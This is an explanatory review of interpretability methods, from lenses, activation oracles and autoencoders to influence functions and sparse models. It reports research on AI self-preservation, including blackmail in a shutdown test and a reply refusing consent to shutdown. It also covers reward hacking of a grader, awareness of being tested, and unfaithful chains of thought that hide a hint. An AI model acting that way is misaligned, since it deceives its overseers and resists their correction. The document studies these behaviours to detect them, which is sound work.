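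The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic exercises, in a list of academic references where the model was about to give the year for volume 36 of a journal. The correct year was 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This part of the circuit therefore does the same job in very different texts, as a general account of the model requires.

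Even in arithmetic, the researchers had mislabelled features when they looked only at example texts. They thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5. Few other tasks let anyone check a label against every possible input. The researchers can follow the addition once it starts, but they don't yet know how the model recognises that a journal reference calls for adding numbers.

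## Can a model's internal states be put into words?

Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 took a trained transcoder, thousands of example sums and people to label the features. Other methods avoid most of this work by translating an activation directly into text. Their output ranges from a few words for the simplest methods to several paragraphs for the most elaborate. Fluent text is easier to read, but it can also contain more made-up details.

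### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a transformer's last step to a vector from an earlier layer:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into token scores, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The result is the token the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. This works well in late layers, but an early layer may store a concept along a different direction from the one the last step uses.

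Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how a small change in one vector changes another. The Anthropic researchers average it over 1,000 prompts, every position $t$ and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

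$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" as $(3, 0)$, but the last step measures it along $(0, 1)$. If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If later layers typically turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, $J_\ell$ turns $(3, 0)$ into $(0, 3)$, which gives "spider" a score of 3.

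Including later positions matters because models often retrieve facts before using them. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where it isn't a likely next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions.

The tuned lens, an older alternative, uses a trained map from each layer to the model's final predictions. If activations about France usually lead to the answer "Paris", the map can learn to output "Paris" before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens does tend to do this.

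### A small set of concepts that carry reasoning

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction, so Gurnee and colleagues could swap the activation's "spider" component for "ant" without changing the rest. The model then answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

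The swap might have worked only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8". If so, swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can reproduce. To test how much this part matters, they represented each intermediate concept by an average of activations, without using the lens, and split that average into its J-space component and the remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part for another concept's changed the answer to match, across 90 questions.

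| Part swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-space component (10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space component held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the other part works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero at the highest setting, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice scores barely changed. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information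 that many brain processes can use. The comparison concerns function, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

The J-lens can also reveal suspicions that affect how a model behaves. In a test that gives Sonnet 4.5 the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when the directions for such words were removed. It still declined in most runs, so the suspicion was only one of its reasons.

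### Corrections to the Jacobian lens

The J-lens found almost nothing readable in the first third of the model, either because early layers contain no such concepts or because the lens fails there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. The R-lens treats some non-linear steps as fixed when it computes the derivatives, so fewer errors build up across layers. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it lists "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size.

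The J++ lens, which Anthropic announced in October 2026, adds a second correction. Some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, so the lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence against the main claim, because the experiment mostly scored how well each lens recovered upcoming words rather than hidden intermediate concepts, and because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The reviewer Anthropic invited replicated the core results on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, but expects the J-lens to miss some concepts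 and show others that aren't there.

In all these versions, each direction still stands for only a single token, which may be why swaps often failed for number words. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101.

### Asking another model about an activation

The words "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show how they are related. In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. They created examples where part of the answer is known, because nobody knows everything an activation contains. In one example, a user tells an assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The decoder receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer that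 the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added two kinds of task to the oracle's training: classification and predicting the text around an activation. Each addition improved results on tasks unlike those in training. In one test, they fine-tuned a model to help users guess the secret word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the word and the model's goal.

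A decoder could score just as well on this test without reading the model's own conclusions. If the activations come from after the model has started giving hints, the decoder could recover the hints and guess the word as a user would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion, where a decoder reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and then answers from that text. The paper proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions. These changes may improve the answers, but they can't by themselves show where an answer came from.

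Oracles are also sensitive to wording and make things up. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked why the model had given an answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up a reason about memorable brand names. They had trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

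### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the main subject of the same work, need no questions with known answers. They resemble sparse autoencoders, except that the activation has to pass through ordinary text:

1. A copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
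2. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and predicts the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the prediction more accurate.

If $z$ is the description, $\hat{h}(z)$ the prediction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, training minimises the error $\mathcal{L}$, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures success:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

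The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that reconstructed activations increasingly well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin by training both copies on summaries containing Claude Opus 4.5's guesses at what a model would represent while reading a text. This gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, which the main training raises to 0.6–0.8. Training on the summaries keeps the text readable, but it also teaches the verbalizer what an explanation should look like, which may bias everything it writes afterwards.

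Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE, so the descriptions probably don't rely on a hidden code. As training progressed, they also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests can't rule out text inversion.

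The descriptions contain false claims about the text at what the researchers call a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. For example, a description might name a king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking whether an individual claim is true. These comparisons use only claims that can be checked against the text, so they don't give an error rate for claims about what the model is thinking.

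### Checking a description against something other than the prompt

One way to check a description of a model's thinking is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a carrot, in which the model plans to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at the line break. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

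In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit changed the model's apparent reason, not just the word it was about to say. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to replicate in the public version of the model.

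Another check is to change the situation and see whether the descriptions change as expected. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if any of the descriptions mentioned such awareness. This method flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts and more than 5% of transcripts in each of 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rates are useful for comparisons, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the descriptions mentioned suspicion of a test less often than the model's own text did.

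In the most convincing case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The descriptions could be wrong in some details and still help people find an error they could verify independently.

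NLAs also helped an AI agent investigate a model whose hidden objective was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. The agent could identify the cause without searching the training data. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so it had the same knowledge in its own weights. This shared knowledge is useful in an audit, but makes it harder to tell how much of a description came from the activation.

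### Does a chain of thought explain the answer?

Models can also describe their reasoning without a decoder by writing a chain of thought, the text that comes before an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this text is not a sufficient explanation unless somebody verifies it. They require the answer to depend on the written steps and the text to include every critical cause of the answer. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though a faithful account can contain mistakes the model actually made.

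Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their reasoning never mentioned it. In a later experiment, researchers put an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

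Other examples come from arithmetic. A model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying digits, but its attribution graph showed a different method. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it is evidence about self-explanation more than about chains of thought.

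Despite this evidence, many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers and estimated that 21.7% relied on this assumption for a central claim. Of 35 medical papers, 14 did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can omit a cause and be incomplete without being unfaithful. They gave three small models hints from a "Stanford professor", from metadata or from black squares that marked an option. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. When they replaced that reasoning with an ellipsis, up to 60% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers changed in the black-squares test, so the reasoning affected answers even though it omitted the hint.

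They also sampled each response many times. If $n$ samples give the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's hint, this score reached nearly 0.9 at 16 samples for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With the other two kinds of hint, more samples barely raised the score. Even the high score is modest evidence of openness, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would score about 0.9 with 16 samples, and a user normally reads one response.

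Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out of the written reasoning doesn't make the remaining steps false. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through that reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. But the model could be writing a biased argument for the hinted option, which would mislead readers about why it chose that option. Readers deciding whether to trust the model need to know about the hint, even if those only checking the arithmetic may not.

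Other evidence also suggests that models use their written steps to reach an answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space directions from Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its reasoning. They suggest that the model was storing intermediate results in the text it wrote instead of in its activations.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

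Researchers can test introspection by adding a concept to a model's activations and asking the model what it detects. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought, and wrote the start of its reply, a claim to have detected one. Without an injection, the model's most likely completion was "elephant". When they added the "lightning" direction while the model read the user's message, it named lightning. It didn't mention lightning elsewhere in the reply, so the injection hadn't simply made the word more likely everywhere.

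Models named the right concept in most trials. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content lowered the rate from 0.54 to 0.09, but disabling random heads did not lower it. This is good evidence that the report depends on a particular internal route. But the reply already claimed to have detected something, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the model can identify a planted concept than that it can notice one.

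Descriptions of experience are harder to interpret. Removing J-space directions made models describe their own processing in flatter, more mechanical language. It had the same effect when they imagined another person waiting for bad news, so the change doesn't show that models base their self-descriptions on self-observation.

### What would falsify a claim about self-explanation?

When a model explains its answer, it might draw on the answer's real cause, or it might invent a plausible reason from the answer alone. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that reading the explanation can't settle this, because a model could use the cause without naming it. Eftekharizadeh told four models that "a domain expert" had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three of the models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Yet in three of the four, at most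 1.8% of explanations gave the expert's opinion as the reason.

Eftekharizadeh proposes that evidence from inside the model should count only if it beats a control that removes the identity of the supposed cause but keeps everything else as similar as possible. The table gives controls for three common kinds of evidence.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Other possible reason | Control |
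|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for any fluent text | Test other components of similar general importance |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Copy activations from runs with a different cue or a neutral text |
| A direction in the activations predicts the cue | The model stores the cue but doesn't use it there | Fit a direction in the same way with shuffled labels |

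None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in the first three models. In the strongest case, a direction predicted the cue very well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and had a bigger effect than a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the expert had named. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits being compared differed in size.

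Eftekharizadeh treats a failed control as "not established" rather than as proof that the explanation ignores the cue, since the explanation might depend on the cue through an untested route. The lightning experiment has some of the controls this standard requires, because different injected concepts produced different reports and random heads worked poorly in place of the relay heads. However, it tested whether a model could name a concept that researchers had planted, which is easier than identifying what caused one of its own answers.

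## How can training help to explain a model?

The methods described so far all study a finished model, but its developers usually also have its training text and copies of its weights from earlier in training. They can also change the training to make the resulting model easier to explain.

### Estimating the influence of a training text

When an AI assistant replies "I do not consent to being shut down", it might be repeating something close to its training text or combining ideas from many sources. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) investigated this by estimating how the probability of the reply would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given text.

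The obvious test is to add the text and retrain, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of texts. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result from the trained model:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the reply, and $\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$ is the loss on the training text $z$. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction that raises the loss on $z$, and the minus sign reverses it because training on $z$ would lower that loss. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse allows large changes in directions that barely affect the model's predictions for other texts, but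 only small ones in directions that would worsen them. The gradient $\nabla f$ converts the change in weights into a change in $f$. With $N$ training texts, adding one extra copy of $z$ changes $f$ by about $\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight and always predicts that weight's value. If its loss on each example is half the squared error, its best weight is the average of its training examples. If 100 examples average 5 and we add one with a value of 25, the new example's gradient is $5 - 25 = -20$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives an estimated increase of $20/100 = 0.2$ in the weight. Retraining would increase it by 0.198.

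Grosse and colleagues studied language models with up to 52 billion weights, whereas the largest model in earlier work of this kind had 300 million. The Hessian of their largest model would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table has 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones together have 17 million. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and much faster.

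The method also requires computing a gradient for every training text searched. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some texts more influential than the ones they found. They also included only the weights in the MLP layers in their calculations.

### From shared words to shared themes

For the reply about being shut down, the 20 texts that most influenced an 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings of words with the conversation. One was a news story about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal is sorry that its human colleagues can't stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in the desert. These two texts share few words with the reply but have a similar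 theme. For programming, mathematics and text in other languages, influence also became more abstract as models got larger.

A few texts had much more influence than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many texts. This is evidence against the models' typical behaviour coming from memorising a handful of passages. It also means that a short list of the most influential texts leaves out much of what contributed to a reply.

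When the models played a role, the most influential texts were mostly examples or descriptions of similar behaviour. Grosse and colleagues take this as evidence of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. I find that plausible for the shutdown reply. However, a fine-tuned assistant wrote that reply, and the influence calculations used a model that had only been pretrained, so we can't tell from them what fine-tuning contributed.

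Most surprisingly, a training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the prompt is "The capital of Italy is", a text containing "Italy's capital, Rome" should therefore help the model much more than one containing "Rome, Italy's capital", a difference that a list of texts on the right subject would not reveal.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

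Influence functions assume that training has found a single best set of weights. Language models have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked their estimates against a different target, which is how the final weights would change if further training reduced the loss on one text while keeping the weights and the other outputs close to where they were. The estimates matched this target well, but the researchers didn't test how well the target matches a full training run. They expect the method to miss larger changes, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

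Retraining tests influence estimates more directly. Researchers can delete the texts with the highest estimates, train again, and see whether the behaviour changes more than it does after deleting random texts. This takes a lot of compute even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours for it.

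According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing a language model's training examples or giving them more weight. Redundancy may be part of the reason. If a hundred texts contain the same fact, deleting one changes almost nothing. The paper compares deleting influential examples with rewriting the responses in those same examples, which changes what the model learns from them.

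*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution methods by whether they improve decisions about pretraining, and argues that their distinctive contribution to those decisions is explanation. This standard would at least test the methods on something developers need, but a method could identify useful kinds of data without correctly ranking texts by their influence on a single reply.

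### Searching for exact matches

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, avoids these approximations. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. Barez and colleagues call this verbatim attribution.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they affected the reply. A common phrase such as "as long as possible" may occur in many documents, and the model might have written it without any particular one of them. Exact matching would also miss the scene with Hal, because only its theme connects it to the shutdown reply. OLMoTrace is therefore better for finding copied text, while influence functions are better for studying how a model generalises.

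Both methods can explain a model that people use, but they require its training data, and influence functions also require its weights. For most commercial models, only the developer has the data or the weights.

### What checkpoints add

Checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training, can show when a behaviour appeared and what else changed at the time. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text much like the copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a story, an induction head makes "Sally" a more likely next word when "Aunt" appears again. It relies on a head in an earlier layer to record which word came before "Sally", so the mechanism normally needs at least two layers.

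In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed transformers of different sizes through training. In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed during a short period early on. In the same period, these models got much better at using earlier text to predict later text, a sudden improvement that one-layer models did not show.

Many things change early in training, so induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could have appeared together by coincidence. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested this by altering the architecture so that a single head could use information about the preceding word, which makes induction heads possible in one layer. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and larger models showed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

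Checkpoints can also explain a weakness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in hidden tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 50 billion tokens. The model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of training and then fell by about a quarter. The decline began when training was hiding about half the tokens, a share that later rose to 80%.

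They then continued training from the final checkpoint for 10 billion tokens in two ways. The MMLU score rose from 0.298 to 0.416 when the share of hidden tokens varied evenly, but fell to 0.280 when the share stayed high. Someone with only the finished weights could have found that the model lacked knowledge, but would have had little chance of finding out why.

Learning dynamics, the study of such changes, is now an active field. Barez and colleagues treat research on how models learn as one of six main orientations in interpretability. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* cites two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one arguing that a science of AI must study training dynamics and the other tracing interpretable units inside language models to their origins in the training data. Like data attribution, this research can explain the models people use,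 but only if the developer kept the checkpoints. Knowing when a mechanism formed doesn't show how it works, so researchers still need the methods from earlier sections.

### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every dimension of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models whose neurons each have only a few connections. This discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons, or from packing many concepts into the same neurons in the way the superposition hypothesis describes.

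They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and usually lowered the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also limited activations, so that about a quarter were nonzero at each point where they applied the limit.

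To measure whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each involve choosing between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss on general Python code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

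One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
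3. If the copied signal is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

This explains both where the head attends and what it copies, whereas the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku left out why heads attend where they do. However, the components aren't entirely separate from the rest of the model, since this circuit uses nine of their 41 connections.

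### A circuit that predicted a mistake

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a later head uses a high average as a sign that the list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail for long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens.

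The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets. These successful predictions are stronger evidence for the circuit's description than its small size is, because the description of a small circuit could still be wrong.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took roughly a day's work each. Even the bracket circuit was more complicated than its description. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide the search.

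*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. Weights of zero need no explanation, so a large share of all the weights in a sparse model can be explained individually.

### The cost, and a bridge to ordinary models

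Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because their scattered nonzero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not to close it.

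For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser also makes it less capable. Adding possible connections while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both capability and interpretability, but the researchers haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as capable as frontier models.

The circuits therefore explain models that nobody uses outside research. To connect these circuits to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators between the two before every attention and MLP block. Training penalizes translation errors, and it also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of a run that starts in one model and switches to the other partway through.

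In a preliminary test with four-layer models, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit on a task about ending a line with a colon had a weaker effect. The results show that some signals in the sparse model correspond to information the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes that information in the same way.

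Bridging a frontier model to a sparse one on all kinds of text would take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart for a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal. They also hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look in them for patterns that recur in ordinary models.

### Sending predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores its input on a list of named concepts and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. A classifier for restaurant reviews might score "good food" and "slow service" and add up their effects. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such models often lose accuracy because the list omits something useful. One remedy is to add a channel for information that no named concept covers.

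*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same accuracy as an ordinary model on text classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples, and extends the approach to generating text. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, appears to be the largest language model of this kind so far. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. An automated system first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics such as politics to styles such as sarcasm.

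The concepts come in at the very end of the model. Steerling splits the transformer's final vector $h$ into three parts and calculates the logit for each token $y$ from them:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the same kind of sum for about three times as many concepts, which the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. $W_y$ is the output vector for token $y$. The final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, so a user can list every concept's contribution to a prediction.

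The sum is always exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. Any vector can be split this way, so the exactness isn't evidence that the concepts matter. The size of the remainder is a better measure. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues found that the concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions on average, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 2 to a logit, the unnamed ones 7 and the remainder 1, the score would be 90% even though most of the prediction came from unnamed concepts. The researchers also tried removing the remainder, which would have raised the score to 100%, but the model lost too much ability.

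### What the concepts cost

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, above Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and below Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Those three models used at least twice as much computation in training. These figures can't show how much the concepts lower performance, because the models also differ in their training data and most of them generate text differently.

Smaller experiments give a fairer comparison. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained matched families of models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the module worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same at every scale. The evidence that the effect is small is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't grow. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million but only 4% in Steerling, so the smallest models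 start with an unusually large handicap, which makes improvement with scale look faster. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 the researchers predicted from the small models.

### Information that leaks around the names

A concept's score can carry information about something other than the named concept, a problem called leakage. Suppose a model gives "sports" a score of 0.71 in texts about men and 0.74 in texts about women. The later calculation can use that difference to predict "he" or "she", but a user would see only that "sports" contributed to the prediction. The reported contribution would be numerically right, but the label would omit the information about gender.

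*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more concept scores reveal about the final answer and about other concepts than they should. These measures strongly predicted how models behaved when someone changed a concept by hand, which is when a misleading label would cause trouble.

Work on images suggests that leakage is hard to avoid without losing accuracy. According to *Concept Flow Models* (2026), the risk rises with the number of concepts. Allowing only yes-or-no concepts and training the two stages separately makes a model much more resistant to leakage but significantly less accurate, according to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026). Steerling has tens of thousands of concepts with continuous scores, and its parts are trained together, so there is reason to expect some leakage there too.

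Steerling's developers tried to limit leakage by replacing its predicted concepts with the correct labels during training. They did this every time at first, and at random about half the time by the end of pretraining. In the next stage they reduced it to zero, because there are no correct labels when people use the model. They also penalised linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts. That correlation rose sharply late in pretraining, and the next stage lowered it by 19%. But even a correlation of zero wouldn't rule out the "sports" problem, where the hidden information is inside a named concept.

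### Do the concepts give control?

If Steerling relies on its concepts, changing one should change what it writes. After pretraining, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues added concept vectors to the model's activations and had a language model rate the text for how well it expressed the concept and how well it read. The combined score was 1.02 out of 2, compared with 1.16 when they described the concept in the prompt instead. About a third of the concepts never activated, however strong the change was, a problem they link to rarer concepts.

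The formula for the logits didn't prevent this failure because it covers only the model's last step, while the researchers made their changes in earlier layers. They fixed much of the problem by training the model to respond to such changes, which helped raise the score to 1.15. The model therefore had to learn to be controllable separately from learning to use concepts.

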